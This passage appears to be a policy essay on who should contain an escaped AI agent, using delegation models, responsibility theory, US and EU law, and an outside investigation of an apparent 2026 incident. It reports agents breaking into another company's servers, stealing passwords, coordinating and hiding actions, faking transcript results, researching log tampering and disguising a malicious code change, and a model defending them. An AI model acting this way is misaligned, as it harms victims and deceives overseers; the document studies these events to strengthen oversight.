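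Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that handing the decision to the expert is better than taking the expert's advice unless the conflict is large compared with the principal's uncertainty. In this example, full delegation beats advice whenever the advice contains any information, because the developer shifts each decision by only b, whereas vague advice leaves out most of what the developer knows. This is a reason to let the developer lead if its bias is small and it understands the incident.

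Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. An expert who expects a veto has reason to propose what will pass instead of what it thinks best. However, a veto can catch mistakes, and in Dessein's model the expert never makes any. The responders who let OpenAI's test run continue on 27 June probably made a mistake.

A neutral go-between can improve on direct advice. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) compares direct advice with a mediator who hears the expert and then recommends an action, which the principal may reject. With the best possible mediator, the loss is b(1 − b)/3. When b is 0.1, mediation barely helps, reducing the loss from 0.0308 to 0.0300. When b is 0.3, it reduces the loss from 0.0833 to 0.0700, because some information now gets through. An independent evaluator could act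 as the mediator if both sides trusted it.

### Setting a minimum response

The remaining option is to let the developer decide within limits. *On the Theory of Delegation* (Holmström, 1984) studies a principal who can't pay the expert to be honest but can restrict the expert's choices. *Optimal Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) describes this as committing to a set of permitted decisions and letting the expert choose the one they prefer. It shows that a continuous range of permitted decisions is best when the two sides' aims are close enough.

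For a developer that leans towards leniency, the range needs a floor, meaning a minimum response. Jain and Roy's expert wants too much instead of too little, so their best rule is a ceiling, but turning the scale around gives the floor. Its best level is b, and the loss has two parts:

- If t is above 2b, the developer wants more than the floor and chooses t − b. The loss is b² in each of these incidents, which make up a share 1 − 2b of the total.
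- If t is below 2b, the developer wants less than the floor and has to settle for b. These incidents average out at exactly b, so the authority could not have picked a better single response for them. They add 2b³/3.

The total is b² − 4b³/3 for b up to 1/2. When b is 1/2, the floor overrides the developer in every incident, so the authority is in effect deciding alone.

| Arrangement | Average loss | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 |
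|---|---|---|---|
| The authority decides alone | 1/12 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| The developer advises and the authority decides | 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3 | 0.0308 | 0.0833 |
| The developer decides freely | b² | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| The developer decides above a floor of b | b² − 4b³/3 | 0.0087 | 0.0540 |

The floor does best in both cases because it keeps much of the developer's knowledge while limiting the damage from its bias. When b is 0.1, the developer already does nearly what the authority wants, so the floor reduces the loss under full delegation by only 13 percent. When b is 0.3, the reduction is 40 percent. Full delegation and unchecked advice are no better than guessing at that level of bias, so even a developer with quite a strong bias can be worth using with the floor in place.

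A minimum requirement might oblige a developer whose agent has broken into someone else's computers to stop every run of that kind and cut the agent's network access, while leaving the developer free to do more. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a minimum of this kind, except that OpenAI can weaken it at any time.

The floor should also rise with the developer's bias. Jain and Roy find that when a principal can commit to limits, the most valuable public news is that the conflict is large, because the principal then knows when to take discretion away. An authority might therefore set a higher floor for a company that is about to sell shares.

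A floor does little in the worst incidents, though, because it rules out only the weakest responses. If b is 0.3 and the incident requires a response of 0.9, the developer can choose 0.6, and a floor of 0.3 doesn't prevent it.

### Keeping to the floor and enforcing it

This reduction in loss depends on the authority keeping its promise. Suppose b is 0.1 and the developer chooses 0.5. The authority can work out that the incident calls for 0.6, and a minister under pressure will want to order the extra 0.1. But a developer that expects this will choose 0.4 next time, and its choices then amount to unchecked advice. The loss rises from 0.0087 back to 0.0308. To benefit from the developer's knowledge, the authority has to accept responses it knows are slightly too weak.

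The authority also has to be able to enforce the minimum, because a developer that can ignore it has full delegation. Enforcement matters more the further the developer's aims are from the authority's. Without it, the loss hardly changes when b is 0.1, but when b is 0.3 the loss rises from 0.0540 to 0.0900, which is worse than never involving the developer.

Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions and depends on who has the information. Urgency, among other things, shifts real authority to the subordinate. In May 2010 the Coast Guard had formal authority over the Macondo well, but BP had most of the real authority. An AI developer could likewise hold most of the real authority over containment if the law sets a minimum standard but officials can't tell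 whether the developer has met it.

A developer might also refuse to take part. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020), one side offers a set of options and the other may reject them all and keep things as they are. For many common patterns of uncertainty, the best offer is still a minimum with freedom above it. But if nobody can compel the developer to take part, a high minimum can lead it to refuse. For example, if refusing means a response of 0, a developer that wants a response of 0.1 would reject a minimum of 0.3, because 0 is closer to what it wants.

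### What the calculation leaves out

The most obvious gap is that a real authority doesn't know the expert's bias, b, but a floor based on a rough estimate is still useful. If the authority sets the floor at 0.1 and the true bias is 0.3, its loss is 0.0633, compared with 0.0540 under the best floor for that bias. If it sets the floor at 0.3 and the true bias is 0.1, its loss is 0.0153, compared with 0.0087. Both losses are smaller than if the authority decided alone. If the two biases are equally likely, the best single floor is about 0.22, slightly above their average.

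The authority could instead offer a choice of terms and see which one the developer picks, but *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that setting the same limit for everyone is best when the principal is sufficiently averse to large errors. A single limit suits AI emergencies, in which large errors are the main worry and there is little time to negotiate.

The bias may also vary between incidents, since a company has more to hide when its agent has done more harm. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, found that with enough disagreement the best rule can exclude intermediate responses. An AI developer, for example, could be allowed to choose only between continuing under supervision and stopping everything. They also found that communication can then help the decision-maker while hurting the expert, which gives the expert a reason to avoid communicating.

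No one knows how often AI incidents will call for each level of response. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) looks for the best rule when the principal, here the government, has no such probabilities. That rule includes a fixed default action and sometimes a range of discretion whose floor and ceiling are drawn at random. A government would struggle to explain to a hospital why it had drawn the minimum response at random, so a fixed floor is probably better, even if it is less than ideal in theory.

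More seriously, the calculation ignores irreversible catastrophe. It treats a failure to act as no worse than an equally large overreaction, but a company can restart a model after a mistaken shutdown and may be unable to recover one that has escaped. If doing too little is four times as bad as doing too much by the same amount, the best floor doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2 when b is 0.1. If it is nine times as bad, the floor triples. When the harm could be permanent, the floor may have to be so high that the developer has hardly any discretion left.

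The same authority may also deal with many incidents, which can make its promises more believable. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2007) study a long-lived principal who faces a series of short-lived experts, and find that when biases are small, a threshold on the expert's discretion is nearly always the best rule. An authority that expects more incidents has a reason not to overrule a developer that respected the floor, since other developers would notice. Over time, it could also estimate each company's bias by comparing the company's choices with what investigators later found. Severe incidents are too rare for either effect to help much, so the law should fix the floor for those.

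Developers can also hand over evidence that outsiders can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes the cheap talk described above from situations where people can withhold information but can't lie about it. If a developer can prove that an incident is mild by opening its logs, the authority can treat a refusal as a bad sign. Developers with mild incidents would then open their logs, and soon only those with the worst incidents would have anything to gain from refusing. This works only if the authority knows that the logs exist and can tell whether they are complete.

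Finally, the calculation assumes that the developer knows the truth, but an agent may have tampered with the developer's records. If an agent alters the logs so that every incident looks trivial, even an honest developer will always choose the floor. With b at 0.1, the authority's average loss is then 0.243, nearly three times its average loss from deciding alone. An authority that suspects tampering would do better to set aside the developer's reading of the incident and decide for itself, even if it knows very little.

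## Whether causing the danger earns or forfeits a role

A minimum response can make even a biased developer useful, but people may still object to the developer taking part. Some think a company whose agent has escaped has a special duty to stop it, much as a driver who knocks down a fence ought to mend it. Others think the company has shown it can't be relied on and should stand aside. These views are largely compatible, because a company can owe its help without having any right to be in charge.

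### Remedial responsibility

In *Distributing responsibilities* (2001), the political philosopher David Miller asks who should put a bad situation right when several people or groups could. He uses "remedial responsibility" to mean the special obligation to do so. It doesn't depend on blame, since a passer-by may have to pull a child out of a pond without having pushed her in.

Miller developed the idea mainly to work out what nations owe one another. According to Dzah (2017), in *Collective Remedial Responsibility and Historical Injustice*, a 2007 book by Miller lists six connections that can single out an agent as responsible. Collins (2016), in *Distributing States' Duties*, defines each of them briefly and treats each as a separate moral reason to act. They were not thinking of AI, but the list fits the July 2026 intrusion quite well:

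- Causal responsibility: someone contributed to the situation, with or without fault. OpenAI did, and so did the people who had left passwords exposed online.
- Outcome responsibility: the situation counts as someone's doing, even if they are not to blame. This fits OpenAI much better than it fits the owners of the passwords.
- Moral responsibility: someone is to blame. OpenAI had warnings and did not act on them properly.
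- Capacity: someone is especially able to help. OpenAI could stop the agents, and Hugging Face could repair its own servers.
- Benefit: someone gains from the victim's trouble, as companies that sell security services may have done.
- Community: someone has a relationship with the victim, such as the government of its country.

Most of these connections lead to OpenAI, so July is an easy case. But if a thief steals a model's weights and runs them on a rented server, the thief is mainly to blame, the developer contributed by building the model, and the cloud company is best able to stop the model. A rule that makes "the responsible party" deal with the problem would not identify which of them should act.

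Thom Brooks, in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, quotes Miller's admission that "there is no algorithm" for weighing the connections in such cases, which leaves people to rely on their intuitions. That may be enough for a long debate about global poverty, but a duty officer responding to an emergency needs more definite guidance.

Even capacity is hard to judge. If a child is drowning, Miller would weigh how effective each potential rescuer is against how hard the rescue would be on them, because the strongest swimmer on the beach may also be terrified of the water. Ballivian (2019) disagrees in *The Capacity to Aid*, arguing that distress affects someone's capacity only if it makes the rescue less likely to succeed, though it may matter morally in some other way.

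A developer will usually say that opening its logs is expensive. On Miller's view, the risk to its trade secrets could count as a reduced capacity to help. Ballivian's view seems better, because the engineers can read the logs just as well whatever the secrets are worth. The authority might promise to keep the logs confidential, but it shouldn't treat the developer as less able to help.

Brooks raises a more serious objection in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*. Under Miller's theory, a state that is to blame for causing suffering may escape having to remedy it, because the theory's other connections point to someone else. He later suggested, in *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities* (2011), that a two-tier procedure could fix a flaw in the theory. Dzah likewise separates identifying the offender, who ought to provide redress, from identifying an agent able to remedy the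 harm. This separation is helpful for AI incidents, since the company that pays for the response need not be the one that carries it out.

This also makes it harder for a developer to pick whichever principle suits it. Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, observes that governments in negotiations tend to choose the principles of fairness that best serve their interests. An AI company could do the same by citing its unique expertise when it wants to lead the response and the thief's guilt when it is asked to pay.

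### The duty that comes from creating a risk

U.S. law generally doesn't require people to rescue strangers. The Restatements of Torts, in which the American Law Institute sets out the law on civil wrongs, include an exception for people who created the danger. Courts often follow the Restatements but don't have to.

Under section 321 of the first Restatement, from 1934, someone who acts innocently and later realises, or should realise, that the act has put others in danger must take reasonable care to prevent the harm. The Second Restatement kept the rule under the same number. Section 39 of the Third, published in 2012, applies it to conduct that creates a continuing risk of physical harm, "even though not tortious" (not itself a legal wrong).

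Nora Freeman Engstrom, in a 2025 review for the legal site Jotwell, adapts an example from the 1934 text. Mel lends his neighbour a car that he reasonably believes is safe. That evening his wife tells him that the brakes were sluggish, but he does not warn the neighbour. The neighbour crashes the next morning. Mel did nothing wrong by lending the car, but he may be liable for keeping quiet.

A developer in Mel's position might have tested its agent carefully and had no reason to expect an escape. Once it knew about the escape, or should have known, it would have to take reasonable care to limit the danger. It could not defend itself by showing that the original test was well designed.

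The rule has limits that matter for AI. It covers physical harm, so an agent that cuts off a hospital's oxygen supply is a much clearer case than one that copies passwords, as the July agents did. The harm must also be a characteristic risk of the conduct. In Engstrom's example, a man takes a friend to a basketball game and the friend falls down the stairs. The rule doesn't require the man to help him, because falling down stairs isn't a characteristic risk of watching basketball. Breaking into computers is plainly a characteristic risk of training agents to hack.

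Courts in 32 US jurisdictions have adopted the rule, but a study by Jonathan Cardi, Ashton Jenne and Chance Villarreal, which Engstrom reviews, found that only Texas and West Virginia cite it frequently. Each of the others has fewer than ten cases that relied on it. One possible reason is that lawyers and judges don't know about it. A government should therefore write the duty into a statute on AI incidents rather than rely on courts to apply the rule.

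The rule requires reasonable care from the person who created the risk, but it doesn't put that person in charge. Engstrom notes that the driver of a stalled car may sometimes do best to sit still. For a developer, reasonable care could mean giving its records to a competent authority and following instructions.

The polluter-pays principle is similar. As Miller states it, someone who harms others by polluting should bear the cost of removing the pollution if possible, or otherwise of compensating the victims. This discourages pollution and holds people responsible for their effects on the world. A factory can satisfy the principle by paying a specialist to clean the river. US oil spill law goes further by making the responsible party also carry out the clean-up, though under government direction.

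### The argument for forfeiture

People who want to exclude the developer can argue as follows:

1. The developer lost control of its agent through carelessness.
2. A company that was careless before the escape will probably be careless in the response.
3. The victims never chose to deal with this company and may reasonably refuse its help.
4. A part in the rescue would launder the company's reputation, because the public would remember the rescue and forget who made it necessary.
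5. The company should therefore have no part in the response.

An escape is evidence that the developer was careless, though not proof. Suppose half of all developers are careful and each have a 1 percent chance of losing control of an agent in a given year, while the other half are careless and each have a 4 percent chance. If a developer loses control, the probability that it is careless rises from 50 to 80 percent.

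That still doesn't show that someone else would do better. Suppose careful engineers would stop their own agent within an hour 90 percent of the time, and careless ones 60 percent. After the escape, the authority should expect the developer to succeed about 66 percent of the time, down from 75. If an outside team without the developer's access would succeed only 30 percent of the time, excluding the developer would be a mistake. Carelessness matters a lot when outsiders are nearly as good or when the company has already failed at the same task. OpenAI restarted its evaluations too early in July. That is a good reason not to leave the next restart to OpenAI, but it hardly justifies refusing the company's list of stolen passwords.

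It also matters whether the carelessness lies with individuals or with the company as a whole. In 1979 an Air New Zealand flight hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing all 257 people on board. Dzah, drawing on the political theorist Anna Stilz, explains that an inquiry traced the crash mainly to poor company organisation, which led to a faulty computer flight plan. Several employees contributed, but none could reasonably have foreseen the disaster. *Responsibility incorporated* discusses a shipping disaster after which an official inquiry found the company "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom, yet the courts didn't hold any individual to account in proportion to what had happened. The paper argues that a company can be fully responsible even if no one in it bears a high degree of personal responsibility.

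If the fault is in how a company passes on warnings and makes decisions, putting its engineers under outside command may remove much of the problem, because they would follow someone else's procedures. It wouldn't help if the company had also been careless in keeping its logs.

The point about victims holds for their own property. Hugging Face would have been entitled to keep OpenAI's engineers off its servers, just as a householder may refuse to let a burglar fix the lock. A victim may also have reasons unrelated to the company's competence, such as wanting to be left alone. *Trust and Distrust* notes that people sometimes decide not to rely on someone for reasons other than distrust.

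But a victim can't reasonably forbid the developer to stop the agent on the developer's own machines, since the agent may be attacking other people too. If each of the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI has informed of incidents could veto the company's part in the response, the angriest one could decide for all the others. A better arrangement would let each victim control access to its own systems and receive the developer's information through the authority if it prefers not to deal with the company.

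The worry about reputation is also justified. In the title of its first statement on the July intrusion, OpenAI described the two companies as partners in addressing a security incident. Someone who read only the title might not have realized that one company's agents had broken into the other.

This is a publicity problem, however, and an authority can deal with it without turning away the developer's engineers. It can make the public announcements itself, say plainly whose agent it was, and forbid the developer to use the response in its marketing. Prosecutors shouldn't treat the help as a favour, since the company owed it, though they may still have reason to be lenient towards a company that reports early.

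Excluding companies from the response for carelessness would also have the odd effect of giving the most careless ones the least work, while other people cleaned up after them. A wrongdoer can lose a privilege, such as command or public credit, but it shouldn't be able to escape a duty by performing badly. The argument is therefore a good reason to take decisions away from the developer, but not to release it from the work.

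### Relying on a company without trusting it

Accepting the developer's help need not mean trusting the company, though some of the resistance to it comes from the feeling that it does. In *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier says that to trust people is to depend on their goodwill, while relying on them requires only that something makes their behaviour predictable, such as habit, fear or greed. Her example is a shop where someone has deliberately poisoned some of the food. People may have no choice but to keep buying there, and they can rely on the shopkeeper to take precautions because he wants to protect his profits.

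An authority can treat a developer the same way. In July, OpenAI's agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems as well as other people's, so the company had a selfish reason to stop them. An authority could have relied on that reason without judging OpenAI's character. Relying on self-interest to produce a full account of the missed warnings would have been much less safe.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Katherine Hawley's view in her 2014 paper *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* is that trust depends on whether the other person has made a commitment, not on that person's motives. For example, someone may regularly bring too much lunch to work because she misjudges how much she will eat. A colleague can come to rely on the leftovers, but she never promised him any, so he has no grounds for complaint if she finishes everything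 one day.

On this view, because OpenAI promised to notify affected parties immediately, victims of a late notice could complain of a broken promise as well as bad luck. An authority should therefore collect specific commitments from developers, even those it expects to break them, so that it can hold them to what they promised.

Hawley doubted that the difference between trust and reliance applies to groups, while Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, argues that it does. The practical advice is much the same either way. Officials should ask what would lead this company to do this particular task properly, and look for help elsewhere if they can't find an answer.

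Relying on the developer carries its own risks because, as Baier points out, the people best placed to harm something are those who created it or look after it. An engineer with the access needed to cancel an agent's passwords may also be able to delete the record of how the agent got them. Baier also describes a babysitter who oversteps by deciding to paint the nursery purple, even if she means well. A developer that is told to stop an agent and also cleans up the server oversteps in a similar way, and may destroy evidence. The authority should specify exactly what the engineers may change.

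### An example with three parties

Suppose an AI developer called Birch ignores two alerts on a Friday. By Saturday its agent is running on Birch's machines and on several rented servers, and it has locked a water company out of its pumping controls. Rowan, a rival with a good safety record, has equally skilled engineers, but they have never worked with Birch's model. A public authority has the legal power to direct the response but employs few specialists. The lockout costs the water company and its customers $50,000 an hour.

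Birch's engineers could stop the agent in two hours, at a cost of $100,000. Rowan's would need four hours with Birch's logs, at a cost of $200,000, or 12 hours without them, at a cost of $600,000. If the authority refused all help from Birch because Birch was to blame, the water company and its customers would lose $500,000 more than if Birch's engineers stopped the agent.

Birch should act, with Rowan's engineers watching. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Birch, working alone, would miss or hide a copy of the agent that later did $1 million of damage. If observers from Rowan halved that chance, they would save $50,000 on average, so they would be worth having even if they slowed the work by half an hour, at a cost of $25,000. They would also be ready to take over if Birch stalled. Williams argues in *Ranking Agents of Justice* that capacity alone is too simple a test of who should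 step in to remedy an injustice, and considers the order in which different agents should act. Here Birch should go first because it has the best access and a duty to act that comes from causing the danger, while Rowan has only its skill.

Birch should pay for the water company's losses, the authority's costs and Rowan's time. *Reparative Justice* (2018) argues that it may be better for a wrongdoer, even a blameless one, to bear the costs of repair than for her victims or uninvolved people to do so. *Distributing Responsibility* (Tadros 2020) describes a widespread view that how fair it is to make someone pay compensation varies with how responsible they are for the harm. Birch ignored two alerts, so it would have little to complain about on either view.

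If the bill bankrupted Birch, nobody would be left to charge under the polluter-pays principle. Miller sees a similar difficulty with old greenhouse gas emissions, since most of the people responsible for them are dead. Governments could require developers to carry insurance or pay into a common fund. Rowan would then help pay for an accident it didn't cause, which is a little unfair to Rowan but less unfair than leaving the water company with the loss.

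The authority should decide, because somebody has to weigh the water supply against the other uses of the rented servers, and neither firm has standing to do that for the public. Rowan has a clean record, but it isn't neutral, since it would gain customers if the authority ordered Birch to delete its model. Birch should still stop whatever it can on its own machines before the authority has assembled, as long as it keeps the evidence.

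The water company should be heard because it knows which pumps matter most and its customers bear the risk. Birch should be heard too, including any engineer who disagrees with its management. BP was to blame for a great deal in 2010, but it was right to argue for keeping the well closed, and officials would have been foolish not to listen. In return for being heard, Birch should have to answer questions.

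Some of these answers would change with the facts. If Birch had taken every sensible precaution, it should still act first, though it might fairly pay a smaller share. If the agent were running only on machines that Birch couldn't reach, Birch could contribute little except information and money. If Birch had released the agent on purpose, or had lied to the authority that morning, its engineers' help could be worse than none. The authority should then give the work to Rowan, accept the delay and add the cost to Birch's bill.

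## Whether outsiders can compel and check the developer's help

The authority in the Birch example could order the company's engineers to act, put a rival's staff beside them and make them answer questions. At the end of 2026, few real authorities could do all of this. The laws on advanced AI made developers publish safety plans and report some incidents, but they gave officials little control over a company whose agent was still running. Even an official with more power would have to judge the company's answers on a subject the company understands much better.

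### What the law already allows

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a safety framework and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to bring it out and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July intrusion injured nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to report it to California.

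New York's RAISE Act is much the same and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states can fine a company that fails to report an incident. Neither law gives officials emergency power to stop a model.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about the most capable general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. But the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and taking a model off the market doesn't end tests the developer is running internally.

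The US federal government has already forced AI models offline once, using a law meant for something else. In an August opinion article, *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, Democratic congressman Ted Lieu (2026) describes how the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive on 12 June 2026 that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. Officials had concluded that the models' safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Lieu complains that the directive set no defined thresholds and offered no option between inaction and a shutdown that people felt around the world. He was promoting his own bill, but the complaint is fair. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they are an awkward way to stop an agent that is misbehaving on its developer's own servers.

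Washington also has a voluntary agreement. According to the Associated Press, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on 29 September that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that nobody can enforce it in court. An outside auditor could be useful if the accord lasts, but officials can't use the accord to make a company open its logs immediately.

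### The kill-switch bill

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. The bill would create a proper emergency power and give it to the Department of Homeland Security, the most obvious candidate for an American commander.

Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. These steps closely resemble the "deployment corrections" that the IAPS researchers proposed in 2023, and the bill uses the same term.

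If the department decided that a serious incident had occurred, the response would go as follows:

1. The secretary consults the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence, then orders the company to take steps in proportion to the danger.
2. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable, preserves the model's weights and operating records, warns users where it can, and confirms that it has complied.
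3. The department checks the confirmation through an audit, operating data, an inspection of the site or some other forensic review.
4. The company can ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court.

The third step is the most valuable. On 23 July, OpenAI staff reported that every workload using its research model's family had stopped, but six days later the company found another checkpoint running. Under the bill, someone outside the company would have had to check the first report. The department could also demand documents and sworn testimony, and the company could not use the cost of its lawyers' time to justify ignoring the order while it appealed.

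Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the bill would give officials neither direct access to a developer's servers nor a switch of their own, so the company's staff would still do the work. The bill therefore fits the second view of the developer's role, in which the company works under outside command. It would add little to the government's ability to act if the company couldn't or wouldn't respond.

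A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. That would be a serious threat to the smallest companies the bill covers, which must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. But a company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in about $110 million a day and might accept the penalty to keep its main product running. The department could also ask the attorney general to seek a court order, which would be more serious to defy.

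The bill would also give a company 15 days to report an incident, so an intrusion as quick as July's could be over long before the department heard of it. Requiring a short notice within hours, followed by a full report, would make much more sense.

The bill also would probably not have covered the July intrusion. It excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it applies to companies that offer the technology in question to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

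A government lawyer could try to argue otherwise, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent that has reached someone else's servers is no longer in one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would have pointed to those words.

The bill doesn't cover the incident in OpenAI's announcement, although it was introduced two days later. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so at least most of it was written before anyone outside the two companies knew what had happened. The department could partly fix the problem, since the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year. But that requirement doesn't extend to the definition of an incident, so Congress should change the bill so that the exemption for testing no longer applies once an agent has left the test.

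Outside testing, the definition is very broad. A system "loses control" if it pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, however little damage it does. That could cover a coding assistant that deletes the wrong database. Officials would need a fairly broad definition to act before the damage is large, but it makes little sense to include ordinary software failures and exclude the Hugging Face break-in.

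The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just chosen as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take over both chambers. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects bipartisan interest but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may move faster.

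IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) describes a bipartisan proposal for national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks. These standards would help victims and other network owners more than they would control developers. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a federal AI department that could order a system disconnected from the internet or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill would also permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which makes it much harder to pass than a bill with only the shutdown power.

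Congress could also weaken the existing duties. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on overseeing advanced AI, would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting and outside-audit duties on developers. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, released a summary in November under which more protective state laws would survive, but Broadband Breakfast reported that no bill text had followed.

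### Six days at OpenAI

No law required OpenAI to open its records to outsiders, so the best inspection of July's events took place because OpenAI agreed to it. Platformer likewise points out that nobody required OpenAI to publish the details it did.

On 29 July, nine days after connecting its agents to the break-in, OpenAI agreed terms with three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, as OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data.

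The terms were much better than METR's earlier ones. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older statement, warns readers not to think that METR had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. METR ran those early tests under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. In 2026 the investigators read the agents' raw reasoning and could publish what they found. They took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

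OpenAI still controlled a good deal. The investigation was limited to seven agreed questions, six of them close to ones METR had already published. They covered which models were involved, what instructions they had, what the agents did and why, how they worked together and hid their actions, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had encouraged this behaviour. The investigators were not to judge OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation or its plans for preventing another breach. The investigation formally covered the period from 26 June, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

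OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues state that they identify every removal that was important to their conclusions. They say OpenAI removed, among other things, some background on how it had trained and used the main model. OpenAI also limited the published report to thirty raw extracts from the agents' reasoning, although the private report contained over a hundred. Wijk and colleagues paraphrased some of the others.

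These limits affect the account of the company more than the account of the agents. The investigators could learn that agents had worked together and what the agents hoped to gain. They couldn't pursue why staff had let the run continue on 27 June because, although that date was within the agreed period, the agreed questions didn't cover the decision. They didn't see OpenAI's own report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job. Readers who treat the two reports as one verified account are giving OpenAI's report too much credit.

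In July, METR had set out a fuller list of what investigators need, which The Decoder summarises in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The investigation fell well short of that list.

| What METR wanted investigators to have | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents |
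| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | About 1,300 transcripts, holding a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, since the causes in training were out of scope |
| Ideally, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | None |

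METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so three people could not have finished one in six days, even with unlimited access.

### Gaps in the records

The investigators tested whether OpenAI had given them most of the relevant transcripts by comparing the transcripts with the message board, which was a separate record. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in the transcripts they had accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

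A check like this catches large omissions more reliably than small ones. If one message in 20 had come from an agent missing from the collection, a random sample of 100 messages would have included at least one of them more than 99 percent of the time. If only one in 100 had, the sample would have included none about 37 percent of the time. Both sets of records also came from OpenAI, a weakness that a larger sample would not fix.

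The agents were another source of error, since some had faked results in their own transcripts. The investigators looked for subtler fakes than the obvious tests they had noticed and found none, but they note that a successful one might leave no trace. OpenAI copied the message board only on 20 July, after agents had gained rights that probably would have let them change it. The investigators thought the agents were unlikely to have altered it much, but couldn't rule it out.

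GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, and the main worry is that it was biased. When the investigators gave Sol a transcript in which an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description, Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol agent defended the agent's conduct on the grounds that other agents had approved it. The investigators found no sign that either Sol agent was lying. They suspected that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so their report may be too favorable to the agents.

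Using another company's model would have reduced that worry but meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's premises, much as Hugging Face used one for its own log, would have avoided this. But it might have been less capable, and with billions of words to read, the resulting errors could have outweighed any accuracy gained by switching models. The best arrangement would be to give two unrelated models the same sample of transcripts and have people read the ones on which the models disagree.

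### Whether it was independent

Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an "excellent precedent" for independent investigation, but some readers thought "independent" was the wrong word. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of their report objected that the investigators had no access to the model responsible for most of the activity and had relied on one of the misbehaving models for their analysis. The commenter thought this method would fail catastrophically against models that really were scheming together. Another reader agreed that the limits were surprising but pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when the first data proved inadequate.

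OpenAI's willingness to provide more data counts in its favour, and the investigators published many details that a nervous company would have preferred to leave out, such as the agents' research into tampering with their own records. But OpenAI could have refused the second visit. The report would then have rested on about 285 transcripts selected by a search for signs of the intrusion, and the public would have had to hope that these were typical.

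METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and the three investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They write that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

This is a conflict of interest as the National Academies define it, even though METR took no money. Any organisation that needs an invitation has the same problem, so singling out METR would be unfair. The remedy is to stop the company from deciding who investigates it. If a public body chose the investigators and set the questions, they wouldn't lose their next investigation by writing a critical report.

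OpenAI let outsiders read its models' raw reasoning within weeks of an incident and came to no obvious harm, which makes it harder for other companies to call such access impossible. But it also set a poor precedent by showing companies that an investigation can leave out their own conduct and its report can still be titled "independent".

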